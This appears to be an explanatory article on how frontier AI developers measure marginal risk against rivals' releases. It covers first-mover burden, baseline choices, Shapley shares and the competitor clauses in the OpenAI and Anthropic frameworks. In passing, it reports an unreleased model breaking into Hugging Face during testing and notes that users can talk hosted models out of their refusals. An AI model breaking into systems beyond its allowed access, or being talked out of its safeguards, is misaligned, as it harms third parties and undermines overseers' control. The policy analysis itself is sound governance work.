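# First-mover burden and race incentives when AI risk is judged against what rivals have already released

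## Marginal risk and the baselines it is measured from

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, test each new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. For example, they check how much it helps someone who wants to make a biological weapon or break into the computers that run a power grid. Nobody can predict with much confidence how many people a model will harm, so developers often estimate only how much it would add to the risk that already exists.

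If the baseline for marginal risk includes models that rivals have already released, a model's measured risk depends on what came out before it. The first developer to reach a dangerous ability must account for the whole increase in risk. A developer that releases a similar model a few months later may have to account for almost none, even if the two models are equally dangerous. The first-mover burden is the extra safeguards, delay or proof required of a developer only because it came first. The dispute is over how such a rule affects companies that are already racing one another.

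### From a capability test to a release

Most large developers have written down how they use test results to make decisions. METR, a research organisation, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published its own version that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such a document. The details differ, but *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes a common sequence. The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

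The sequence starts with a threat model, which describes who might use an AI model to do harm and how. Developers and outside specialists pick a catastrophe, such as a chemical weapons attack, break it down into the tasks an attacker would have to complete, and mark the tasks where a model could help. The detail matters because attackers need different kinds of help. A novice copying a known chemical agent needs patient instruction, while a skilled team designing a new pathogen needs something closer to original research.

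The developer derives a capability threshold from the threat model, which is a level of dangerous ability at which its own rules require stronger safeguards. One of Meta's examples is PhD-level proficiency in biology. If a model tests above the threshold, the developer needs to limit harm from it by training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring how people use it, limiting who gets access, and guarding the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, with which anyone can run a copy). The developer then judges whether the risk that remains with those safeguards is acceptable for the kind of release it is considering. Publishing the weights is harder to justify than offering a hosted service, because the company can switch a service off.

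Older industries set numerical limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives the American aviation limit on failures that would prevent safe flight and landing as one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. Most frontier AI developers have no such figure. They use capability thresholds as a proxy for risk, but these omit much of what determines harm, such as who is trying to cause it.

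It can be hard to tell even whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter tier of protections before it had determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) cite this case in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit.

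A developer can compare its model with what is already available at two points in this process. It may first ask whether a capability counts as dangerous at all, given what people can already do with a search engine. Later, it may ask whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable, given what else is on the market. The Frontier Model Forum treats the choice of comparison as most important at this later point, when the company decides whether to release.

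### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total risk a model poses, without subtracting the risk other sources already pose. Marginal risk is the risk with the model minus the risk in a stated comparison world, called the baseline.

Suppose a thousand people try to make a dangerous toxin with a new model's help, and 30 of them succeed. The absolute risk is 30 in 1,000. If 20 of the same thousand would have succeeded anyway with a search engine and some textbooks, the model's marginal risk from that baseline is 10 in 1,000.

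Marginal risk is easier for developers to estimate than absolute risk. Williams and colleagues explain that catastrophes are rare, depend heavily on circumstances and have left little evidence to count. A comparison can be informative even when the underlying probabilities are uncertain. To test how much a model helps people make a toxin, a developer can use a harmless substitute and give one group of volunteers the model and another only the internet. The developer doesn't need to know how many would-be poisoners exist, because that number is the same on both sides of the comparison. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related problem, in which an organisation is replacing an existing process with an AI system but the true outcomes needed to score either one may arrive late, cost too much to collect or never become known. The paper proposes a way to compare the two without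 those outcomes.

The volunteers' results show that the model raises the success rate by half, but not how much harm follows. An extra 10 successes per 1,000 attempts means one more success in a decade if there are ten real attempts a year, and a hundred more every year if there are 10,000. Judging whether the world as a whole is becoming too dangerous still requires something like the absolute figure.

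### Choosing the comparison world

Williams and colleagues describe four baselines a developer might use: human performance on the same task, the world at some past date, the developer's own earlier model, and a competitor's model. The invented toxin case, with a few more invented numbers, shows how much these baselines can differ. The new model's absolute risk is 30 in 1,000 in every row.

| Baseline | Comparison world | Successes per 1,000 in that world | Marginal risk of the new model |
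|---|---|---|---|
| Human performance | Help from a trained chemist | 45 | −15 |
| A past date | Search engine and textbooks of 2021 | 20 | +10 |
| The developer's own earlier model | Last year's model | 26 | +4 |
| A competitor's model | A rival's model now on the market | 29 | +1 |

The negative figure in the first row is less reassuring than it looks, because few poisoners have a chemist willing to help them. It measures the model's skill better than it measures the danger. The developer's own earlier model is the most practical baseline, because the company has both models and can give them identical tests, but a small increase in risk is reassuring only if the earlier model was acceptable. A competitor's model is harder to use, because the developer has to judge the abilities and safeguards of a product that another company built and may not fully describe.

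Comparison with competitors is also unusual outside AI. European transport regulation has a relative standard, known by the French acronym GAMAB ("globally at least as good"), under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This requirement tightens as trains and signals get safer. When an AI developer instead compares its model with a rival's weakly protected one, the requirement loosens if the rival lowers its standards. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept lower safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

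Two developers can both report a low marginal risk but mean different things, because they measure it from different baselines. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, reviewed developers' policies and found them inconsistent in specifying which baseline they use. They distinguish a pre-AI baseline, which is a world without modern AI systems (for example, one with only the technology of 2023), from a post-AI baseline, which includes the most risk-enabling models already available.

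They worry about a drift from the former to the latter, because each model may then look safe as an increment while the total risk becomes unacceptable, a problem others call risk creep. They recommend that developers state which baseline they use, become more open about the factors behind their risk estimates, and prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it is unacceptably high. Besides this disclosure, the last recommendation requires somebody to track the total, because a developer that measures only increments from the current world cannot tell when aggregate risk has reached that level.

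The pre-AI label is a little loose, because Williams and colleagues give "models that were available in 2023" as an example of a past-date baseline, and GPT-4 and Llama 2 were both in use that year. It is clearer to divide baselines by whether they change over time. A fixed baseline is the world at a stated past date, with or without AI, such as the tools available in 2021 or the best AI models of 2023. A rolling baseline is the world at the time of the decision, including models that rivals have released. In the toxin case, a developer that uses a fixed 2021 baseline will still find +10 if it reassesses the same model in five years. With a rolling baseline, it finds +1 today and perhaps zero next spring, depending on what its rivals release. The developer's own earlier model fits neither description, since that baseline changes only with the developer's own releases.

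The Frontier Model Forum's report uses "marginal risk assessments" to mean comparisons with a rolling baseline, and contrasts them with "static historical standards". In the more common usage, marginal risk can be measured against either a static or a rolling baseline.

### Where the reasoning came from

Marginal risk became prominent in AI policy through an argument about open models, whose weights anyone can download. By late 2023 the United States government had ordered a report on these models, the European Union was deciding how far to exempt them from its AI Act, and several researchers had warned that they would help people make weapons or run scams. In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) replied that the critical question was how much risk open models add relative to closed models or to existing technologies like search engines,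 and that there was little evidence on this.

Two months later, the same group set out a full method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). Analysts using it name the threat, describe the risk and the defences that exist without open models, show what open models add, consider how easily defences could adapt, and state the remaining uncertainties. The paper's simplest example is a language model that gives out biological information also found on Wikipedia, which duplicates an existing risk. A summary by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) cites an MIT study as a cautionary example because it lacked such a comparison.

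Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to seven earlier analyses and judged six incomplete, though they stressed that an incomplete analysis might still be right. They also worked through two cases themselves. They found that open models at the time added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because attackers and defenders had long had similar tools. The marginal risk was considerable for fake sexual images of real people, since open image models let non-experts produce them easily and can be tuned to depict a particular person. They wrote that the method was not a complete basis for release decisions because it does not provide a way to weigh benefits against risks.

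Those verdicts describe the models of early 2024 and are weak evidence about today's. The form of the argument is still in use. It began as a way to test claims about a whole class of models, and developers have since adopted it in their rules for their own releases. Because the comparison included closed models, one company's product could be part of the baseline for another's from the start.

### The case for a rolling baseline, and the charges against it

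The Wikipedia example also applies to rivals. Suppose the rival's model in the toxin case is free to download, and all thousand people know about it and can use it. A second developer that blocks toxin questions on its own model reduces the number of successes from 30 to 29. The same block may turn away pharmacologists and emergency doctors, because similar abilities help with drug discovery and weapons. Withholding what is freely available elsewhere therefore prevents little harm and denies help to people who would have used it well. Anthropic and OpenAI gave a version of this argument in their 2025 safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues, who are critical of the practice, grant that it is intuitively reasonable.

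A fixed baseline also becomes less useful over time. People will not go back to the tools of 2021, and the threats they face change for reasons unrelated to AI. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a developer that holds to an old standard on its own could be at a disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards, and might not be able to maintain that standard without a binding industry-wide one.

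Critics answer that the argument excuses too much. The online post *marginal risk is bs* imagines a laboratory doing gain-of-function research (making pathogens more dangerous in order to study them) with security so poor that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. That is about 11% over a year, however careless other laboratories are. On the other side, Williams and colleagues note that when several laboratories already work with a virus, people sometimes treat the added risk of one more as fairly low, though these laboratories operate under strict regulators and frontier developers do not.

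Much of the dispute concerns incentives, and critics make three charges. The first is that a rolling baseline rewards speed, because a company that releases early changes the baseline against which everyone else's models are judged. This seems to conflict with the first-mover burden, which appears to discourage going first. The second is that a rolling baseline penalizes caution, because a developer that holds a model back to build better safeguards enters the market after less careful rivals have captured it and set the terms. The third is that a single release gives everyone else permission to follow. On this view, the method lets "the least responsible actor", as Williams and colleagues put it, set the baseline for the industry, and one company that abandons the common standard could lead the others to abandon it too.

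## Why the same model gets a different verdict depending on when it arrives

All three charges depend on the fact that, under a rolling baseline, identical models can get opposite verdicts if they arrive at different times. In an invented example, three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, build the same model and release it in that order, without safeguards. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1% if nobody has released such a model, 3% once one is out, 3.2% with two and 3.3% with three. All three developers follow a rule that a release may add at most 0.5 percentage points to the yearly risk.

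| Developer | Yearly risk before and after release | Points added, rolling baseline | Points added, fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1% → 3% | 2.0 (fails) | 2.0 (fails) |
| Birch | 3% → 3.2% | 0.2 (passes) | 2.0 (fails) |
| Cedar | 3.2% → 3.3% | 0.1 (passes) | 2.0 (fails) |

The last column compares a world containing only that developer's model with the original world at 1%. A developer could instead compare the current total with the original 1%. This gives differences of 2.0, 2.2 and 2.3 points, and all three still fail.

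The later increments are small because the example assumes that most people who would misuse Birch's model can already misuse Alder's. A rolling baseline still counts all the risk, since the three increments add up to the whole increase of 2.3 points. It attributes nearly all of that increase to Alder because Birch and Cedar are measured after Alder has already added 2 points. The fixed-baseline figures add up to 6 points because they count the same misusers three times. A fixed baseline treats identical models alike, but adding up its results doesn't give the total risk.

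*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a fixed comparison, advising policymakers to ask whether AI models present risks beyond those society is used to from prior technologies, such as search engines. Alder, Birch and Cedar would all get the same answer, because Alder's release does not change what a search engine could do.

The limit in the example is a number of percentage points, not a percentage increase. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends this form because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A percentage limit would also make the order of arrival matter more, because the allowance would grow with the existing risk. If each release could raise the existing risk by a tenth, Alder could add 0.1 points to a risk of 1%, while Birch could add 0.3 points to a risk of 3%.

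Birch passes only because Alder released its model after failing the test. If Alder had obeyed the rule, the yearly risk would still be 1%. Birch would then have been first, added 2 points and failed, and Cedar would have failed too. Each developer in turn faces the strict requirement until one releases the model without meeting it, perhaps because it has no such rule or misjudged its own model. The Frontier Model Forum warns that irresponsible actors might release risky models and shift the baseline for everyone.

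### What the first-mover burden is, and what it is not

The first-mover burden is what a developer must do to release a model when it reaches a capability first, beyond what it would have to do with the same model and evidence if a rival had already released an equivalent. Alder has to remove at least 1.5 of its model's 2 points of risk, through safeguards, a narrower release or a delay until defences improve. Birch doesn't have to remove any. Alder's burden is therefore 1.5 points of risk reduction, plus the time and money that takes.

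A strict rule does not necessarily create a first-mover burden. Under the fixed baseline, all three developers have to remove 1.5 points, so they have more to do as a group, but Alder faces no extra requirement for coming first.

First-mover burden is distinct from the first-mover advantage that business scholars study. Lieberman's encyclopedia entry *First mover advantage* defines the latter as the benefit a firm gains by entering a new market early. A pioneer may, for instance, keep its technology proprietary or make it costly for customers to switch to a rival. Pioneers also have disadvantages, which *First Movers Advantages*, an earlier paper by Lieberman and Montgomery, describes as essentially the advantages of late entrants. Followers can copy pioneers' research and avoid their mistakes.

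All of this concerns profit, while the first-mover burden concerns what a developer must do to satisfy a safety rule. Alder could bear the whole burden and still earn more than its rivals, and Cedar could avoid it but arrive after customers have chosen other developers.

The burden is also separate from the uncertainty around any new capability, though the two are easy to confuse. In the example, Alder, Birch and Cedar all know the exact risks, and their identical models still get different verdicts. When there is uncertainty, it makes sense to ask the first developer for more evidence, because there may be no established tests and no record of how people misuse the capability. It also makes sense to ask for less once others have gained experience.

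Medical devices provide some evidence on the delay and expense of being first in an approval process. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), by Ariel Dora Stern, found that pioneering devices spent 34% longer, or 7.2 months, in regulatory approval than the devices that followed them. Approval times were largely unrelated to how novel the technology was. The trade site Fierce Biotech, in *Device industry suffers from first-mover disadvantage due to FDA regs*, reports Stern's estimate that the delay costs $6.7 million, on top of an average of $94 million to bring a high-risk device to market. It adds that many of the long delays affected devices that regulators had put in a new product category, and that the longest delays were not for unprecedented products.

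*Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* attributes Stern's finding partly to regulators writing guidance after they have dealt with the first entrant. It also notes that makers of first-of-their-kind products lack clinical data to draw on. Earlier studies of drugs, however, found that early movers had a regulatory advantage.

The device study shows that a pioneer can face a longer process even when its technology is not especially new. It is weaker evidence about AI baselines, because a lack of guidance would slow the first device even if regulators judged every device against the same fixed standard. Published guidance and shared test methods could shorten a pioneer's delay, but they would not change the calculation in the example, where Alder adds 2 points and Birch adds 0.2.

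### Order of arrival and the Shapley value

A model's marginal contribution depends on the model itself and on which models are already available. If Alder had arrived third, it would have added 0.1 points and passed without any changes.

Developers can also get a small figure by including rivals' future models in the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* calls it unclear whether a company's risk estimates should take account of the systems it expects from competitors. Suppose that Alder, Birch and Cedar each assume that the other two will release whatever happens. Each calculates that its own release would raise the yearly risk from 3.2% to 3.3%, an increase of 0.1 percentage points, and passes. All three then release, and the risk rises from 1% to 3.3%, although none has reported adding more than 0.1 points. No one has counted the increases of 2.0 and 0.2 points from the first two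 releases, because each developer treated its own release as the last. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns of this outcome, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to do so.

If the order of arrival is largely luck, it seems unfair to hold Alder responsible for 2 points and Cedar for 0.1. The post *marginal risk is bs* suggests that one developer's marginal risk should "naively" be the total risk divided by the number of frontier developers, which is between three and ten depending on how one counts, but then doubts that this holds. In any case, an equal share of the total is different from the amount by which the risk rises when one more developer releases a model.

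Game theory has a general method for calculating such shares. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide a surplus among players who had produced it together. The Shapley value is a player's average marginal contribution over all possible orders of arrival, with every order treated as equally likely. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, gives a formula that can be written for developers as follows:

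Share of developer *i* = Σ [(*s* − 1)! × (*n* − *s*)! ÷ *n*!] × [*v*(*S*) − *v*(*S* without *i*)]

The sum covers every group *S* of developers that includes *i*. The group has *s* of the *n* developers, and *v*(*S*) is the risk that their models jointly add. The right-hand bracket is the risk *i* adds by joining the rest of the group. The left-hand bracket is the fraction of all possible orders in which *i* arrives just after the rest of the group and before everyone else. An exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, or 6.

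In the example, any one model adds 2 points, any two add 2.2 and all three add 2.3. Alder's share has three parts:

- Alder arrives first in a third of the orders and adds 2 points, which contributes 0.667.
- It arrives second in another third, after either Birch or Cedar, and adds 0.2 points, which contributes 0.067.
- It arrives last in the remaining third and adds 0.1 points, which contributes 0.033.

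The total is 2.3 ÷ 3, or about 0.77 points. Birch and Cedar get the same figure.

Serrano lists four conditions that Shapley placed on a fair division. The shares must add up to the total, players who contribute the same to every group must get equal shares, a player who contributes nothing must get nothing, and the division of two combined problems must equal the sum of the separate divisions. Shapley proved that only one method satisfies all four. Because the three models here are identical, the first two conditions are enough to give each developer a third of the 2.3 points.

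The full calculation matters when the players differ. Serrano's example is a parliament of 100 seats in which one party has 35, five others have 13 each, and a bill needs 51 votes. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, the large party gives it a majority only when it joins third or fourth. That happens in a third of all orders, so the large party has a third of the power.

The Shapley value divides the 2.3 points among the three developers once they have all released their models. This could be useful if, for example, they had to contribute to a compensation fund. But the calculation takes the group and the total as given, so it can't determine who may release a model or whether anybody should have created that total.

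It would also make a poor release rule, because each developer's share falls as more developers arrive. Alder's is 2 points when its model is the only one, 1.1 after Birch's release and 0.77 after Cedar's. With three developers, every share is still above the limit of 0.5 points, so all three fail, as they would against a fixed baseline. But if two more developers followed and added 0.05 and 0.02 points, the total would be 2.37 and each of the five shares would be about 0.47. Every developer would then be under the limit, even though the total risk would be higher than when Alder's model was the only one and failed.

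### Counting capabilities or counting access

So far, nobody in the example has used safeguards. Suppose instead that Alder meets its burden by installing safeguards, so its release adds only 0.3 percentage points. Alder passes, and the yearly risk rises to 1.3%.

Birch now releases the same model without safeguards. The people Alder turned away can go to Birch, and the yearly risk rises to about 3%. Birch has added 1.7 percentage points, exactly the risk that Alder's safeguards had prevented.

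Whether Birch passes depends on what it counts as already available. A capability-counting baseline treats a dangerous capability as present once any released model has it, however well guarded. Birch would reason that Alder's model already has the capability, so the yearly risk is already 3% and another model adds only 0.2 points. Birch would pass, but wrongly, because the yearly risk before its release was 1.3%. An access-counting baseline includes only the help that a would-be misuser can get despite safeguards, which makes the increment 1.7 points, and Birch fails.

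| Baseline used to judge Birch's unguarded model | If Alder's model is unguarded | If Alder's model is guarded |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 2.0 (fails) | 2.0 (fails) |
| Capability-counting | 0.2 (passes) | 0.2 (passes) |
| Access-counting | 0.2 (passes) | 1.7 (fails) |

The two rolling baselines agree when Alder's model is unguarded, because anyone who wants the capability can then use it. Order therefore still matters under access-counting. Birch still gets a small figure if Alder has made the dangerous help available, but no longer gets one merely because Alder has built a model that could provide it.

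The Shapley value also differs between the two developers in the guarded case. Alder adds 0.3 points if it comes first and almost nothing if it comes after Birch, so its share is about 0.15. Birch adds 2 points if it comes first and 1.7 if it comes second, so its share is about 1.85. The shares were equal in the earlier calculation because the releases were identical, which is no longer true once one developer has installed safeguards.

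The two rolling baselines are easy to conflate. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) uses an access-counting test when it holds that an open model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates capabilities that are "already cheap and accessible elsewhere". The same document says that marginal risk analysis lets developers match their precautions to a release's capability relative to the closed-source frontier, and it reserves the most intensive evaluation, auditing and monitoring for open models that exceed that frontier. This is closer to capability-counting. If Birch published the weights of a model that equalled Alder's guarded one, the model would fall outside the most demanding tier because it would not exceed the frontier, even though it would give everyone help that Alder had withheld.

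### Measuring what people can actually obtain

Access-counting is harder to apply because Birch has to find out how well Alder's safeguards work, rather than assume that a closed model is safe. Kapoor and colleagues compared open releases with restricted ones and argued that analysts should examine how well the restricted model's defences work, since users can sometimes get around the safeguards on a hosted service. If people can easily talk Alder's model out of its refusals, the true baseline is above 1.3%, and Birch's increment is below 1.7 points.

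Birch can also underrate Alder's safeguards because, as Williams and colleagues note, companies may keep some of them confidential. In the example, Birch would pass if it put the current risk at 2.5% or more, because its model would then appear to add no more than 0.5 points. That estimate would be at least 1.2 points too high. The error is large, but it would save Birch the cost of safeguards, and Williams and colleagues warn that competitive pressure may reinforce a company's tendency to underestimate its rivals' protections.

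The baseline can also change after the verdict, because a provider can switch off a hosted model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a provider cannot effectively recall published weights. Suppose Alder offers its unguarded model as a hosted service. Birch then measures an increment of 0.2 points for its own model and publishes the weights. Alder later recognises its mistake and shuts the service down, but the yearly risk falls only from 3.2% to 3%, and Birch's model now adds 2 points to the risk in the original world. Birch's measurement was correct at the time, but it compared a permanent release with a temporary one. An access-counting baseline for open weights should include only help that is likely to remain available.

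These difficulties affect how accurately Birch can measure its increment, but not what follows when Alder fully meets its burden. The rolling baseline then rises only from 1% to 1.3%, and the rule would have capped it at 1.5%. An unguarded model from Birch would add 1.7 points, so Birch has to remove at least 1.2 of them before release. Alder had to remove 1.5. The first-mover burden, which is the difference between the two, has therefore shrunk from 1.5 points to 0.3.

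Under a correctly measured rolling baseline, Birch may therefore release an unguarded model only if an earlier developer released the capability without adequate safeguards, or if that developer's safeguards later failed. But the baseline has still moved by 0.3 points, and it can move again with every release that passes.

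## How company rules let a rival's release lower the bar

A later developer can use a rival's release to justify weaker safeguards only if its own rules allow the comparison. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them refer, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to rivals' models. These six frameworks belong to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

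Some of these rules let a rival's release affect whether a new model crosses a capability threshold, and others let it affect the safeguards required once a model has crossed one. OpenAI ties its biological threshold to a past date but lets rivals' releases affect the safeguards it requires.

### OpenAI's fixed threshold and adjustable safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (Version 2, April 2025) sets out the company's rules for preventing severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, with two capability thresholds for each area. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI generally needs adequate safeguards before releasing it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs them during development.

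OpenAI rates a model High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 would. Because this baseline is fixed, a model above the threshold stays there however many similar models rivals release. OpenAI applies a similar test when it chooses which dangers to track. The harm must be "net new", meaning that people could not already cause it without frontier AI, using existing tools such as those of 2021.

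The other two areas have different baselines. For AI research, OpenAI compares a model's effect with what its own researchers could do in 2024. For cyberattacks, a model reaches High if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to operating on a larger scale, and OpenAI gives no date for this baseline. A developer could argue that a bottleneck no longer exists once a rival's model has removed it, though OpenAI does not make this argument in the framework.

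Section 4.3, which has the title "Marginal risk", concerns safeguards. It applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability and does not install safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI reasons that such a model could significantly raise the risk in the world and limit how much its own safeguards can achieve. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, on four conditions:

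- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

Suppose Birch, the second developer in the earlier example, followed this rule. Section 4.3 would not apply if Alder had released its model with comparable safeguards, so Birch would have to meet its usual requirements. If Alder had released the model without safeguards, Birch could weaken its own. Birch would still have to be more protective than Alder, but almost any measure would be enough. The main limit on Birch would be the condition about overall risk, and section 4.3 does not define a meaningful increase. If Birch used the example's limit of 0.5 percentage points, it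 could remove nearly all its safeguards, because even an unguarded release would add only 0.2 points.

Section 4.3 is mostly access-counting, because it depends on the rival's safeguards as well as its capability. However, it can apply once a rival has developed a model, even if the rival has not released it. An unreleased model does not help outsiders unless somebody steals it. If OpenAI applied the condition about overall risk strictly, it could not lower its safeguards in response to a model that nobody outside the rival company could use.

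OpenAI also considers rivals' releases in its ordinary decisions, under section 4.2. Before a release, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. One of the four factors it considers is the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds, taking into account any public evidence of those companies' safeguards.

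OpenAI does not explain how this baseline should affect the group's judgement. A high baseline could make the group more lenient, because the new model would add less to it, or stricter, because the total risk would already be closer to an unacceptable level. If the group became more lenient, OpenAI could approve weaker safeguards without formally adjusting its requirements, and section 4.3's conditions would not apply. The comparison might still become public, because OpenAI has committed to publishing its reasoning for major releases, though it may summarise or redact that reasoning.

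According to Williams and colleagues, OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had no competitor clause. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented version 2 as bringing stronger requirements for minimising severe risks, but the update also gave the company a way to relax those requirements.

### The rewrite of OpenAI's framework

Section 4.3 may not remain in force for long. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. Two events led to the rewrite, and neither involved a rival's release. OpenAI had found that its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and during testing one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

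Two weeks later, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so, and required stronger safeguards. The announcement still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework, in which OpenAI had said it expected to update the document before any of its models became Critical. Section 4.3 remains OpenAI's stated rule until it publishes a replacement.

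OpenAI wrote its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It keeps the 2021 baseline for biological and chemical weapons. It also covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, starting at just over 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

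OpenAI commits in its Frontier Governance Framework not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. The framework's parts on accepting risk and choosing safeguards have no equivalent of section 4.3 of the Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI (2026) announced the Frontier Governance Framework, it described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so both apply. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards under section 4.3, it would still have to find the remaining risk acceptable under the Frontier Governance Framework. It could still compare its models with rivals' when making that judgment, because it lists market analyses and insights from other deployed models among the sources for its risk assessments.

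According to Williams and colleagues, the European code appears to let developers compare themselves with open models when they assess security risks, which its rules on protecting models address. They find it less clear whether developers may do the same for safety risks.

### Anthropic's move from an exception to a conditional policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, made only a narrow allowance for rivals' actions. Williams and colleagues recount that Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The example given was a clearly bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless somebody stopped it, when AI would help with the defence. Even then, Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments.

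In October 2024, Anthropic added a much broader competitor clause to version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and kept it through version 2.2 of May 2025. Under this clause, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add only a small amount of risk. If it used the clause, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

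This clause was looser than the one OpenAI adopted six months later, because it did not require Anthropic to rigorously confirm what the rival had done or to remain more protective than the rival. Like an access-counting rule, it depended on the rival's safeguards, but it also allowed Anthropic to act on a capability the rival had not yet reached. Acting on a capability before the rival reaches it creates the same problem as when Alder, Birch and Cedar each counted the others' future releases.

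Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February 2026, lists two sets of measures for each capability threshold. The first is the safeguards Anthropic plans to use whatever other companies do. The second is what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic does not commit to following those recommendations on its own.

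Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which the overall risk depends on several developers. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued without strong ones, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

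Anthropic also described its previous policy as a commitment to acceptable absolute risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This description is true of the policy's main commitment but omits the competitor clause in versions 2.0 to 2.2.

The two lists differ more for some dangers than for others. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic commits to keeping protections at least as strong as its existing ones. It expects to meet its industry recommendation continuously but does not guarantee it. For models that could help create novel weapons, the industry recommendation would probably require much stronger security, enough to make stealing the weights difficult even for well-resourced attackers. Anthropic itself plans to apply its existing protections, or stronger ones,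 to a wider range of uses and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the threats.

Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to use the competitor clause to justify falling below its required safeguards. Under version 3, it can fall short of the industry recommendation without using an exception, because it never committed to meeting that recommendation unilaterally. Some stricter commitments in an appendix depend on competitive conditions, such as Anthropic having a significant lead.

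A rival can also lead Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards. Under the same appendix in version 3.4, if a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic commits to making a significant effort to match it. Anthropic does not promise to delay a release in the meantime.

### What version 3.4 requires of a marginal-risk argument

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, includes a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote gives, as an example of "otherwise", a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. If Anthropic uses that comparison, a rival's 2026 model cannot make Anthropic's model look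 less dangerous. Because 2023 is only an example, the date is less firm than it would be in a definition.

Version 3.0 did not have this reference. Anthropic (2026) lists a revision of the novel-weapons threshold in version 3.3 of 26 May, and the company probably added the reference then. A model crosses the threshold for known weapons if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, but Anthropic does not state a baseline for measuring that help.

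The 2023 reference concerns whether a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic can still use marginal risk when deciding whether to go ahead with a model. It defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own systems pose relatively less risk given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" should exclude a risk that a rival could still reduce, perhaps by fixing its safeguards or withdrawing a hosted model, but Anthropic does not explain how it would decide that a risk is unavoidable.

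Anthropic sets out its reasoning in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. For each threat, it must discuss the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. It also commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds relatively little to the risk from other developers' systems.

Further requirements apply if Anthropic decides that AI systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk. The report must then cover:

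- how Anthropic's current and future models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors
- how that comparison affected its risk assessment
- any benefits of keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier
- what it has done to raise public awareness of the risks and encourage regulation.

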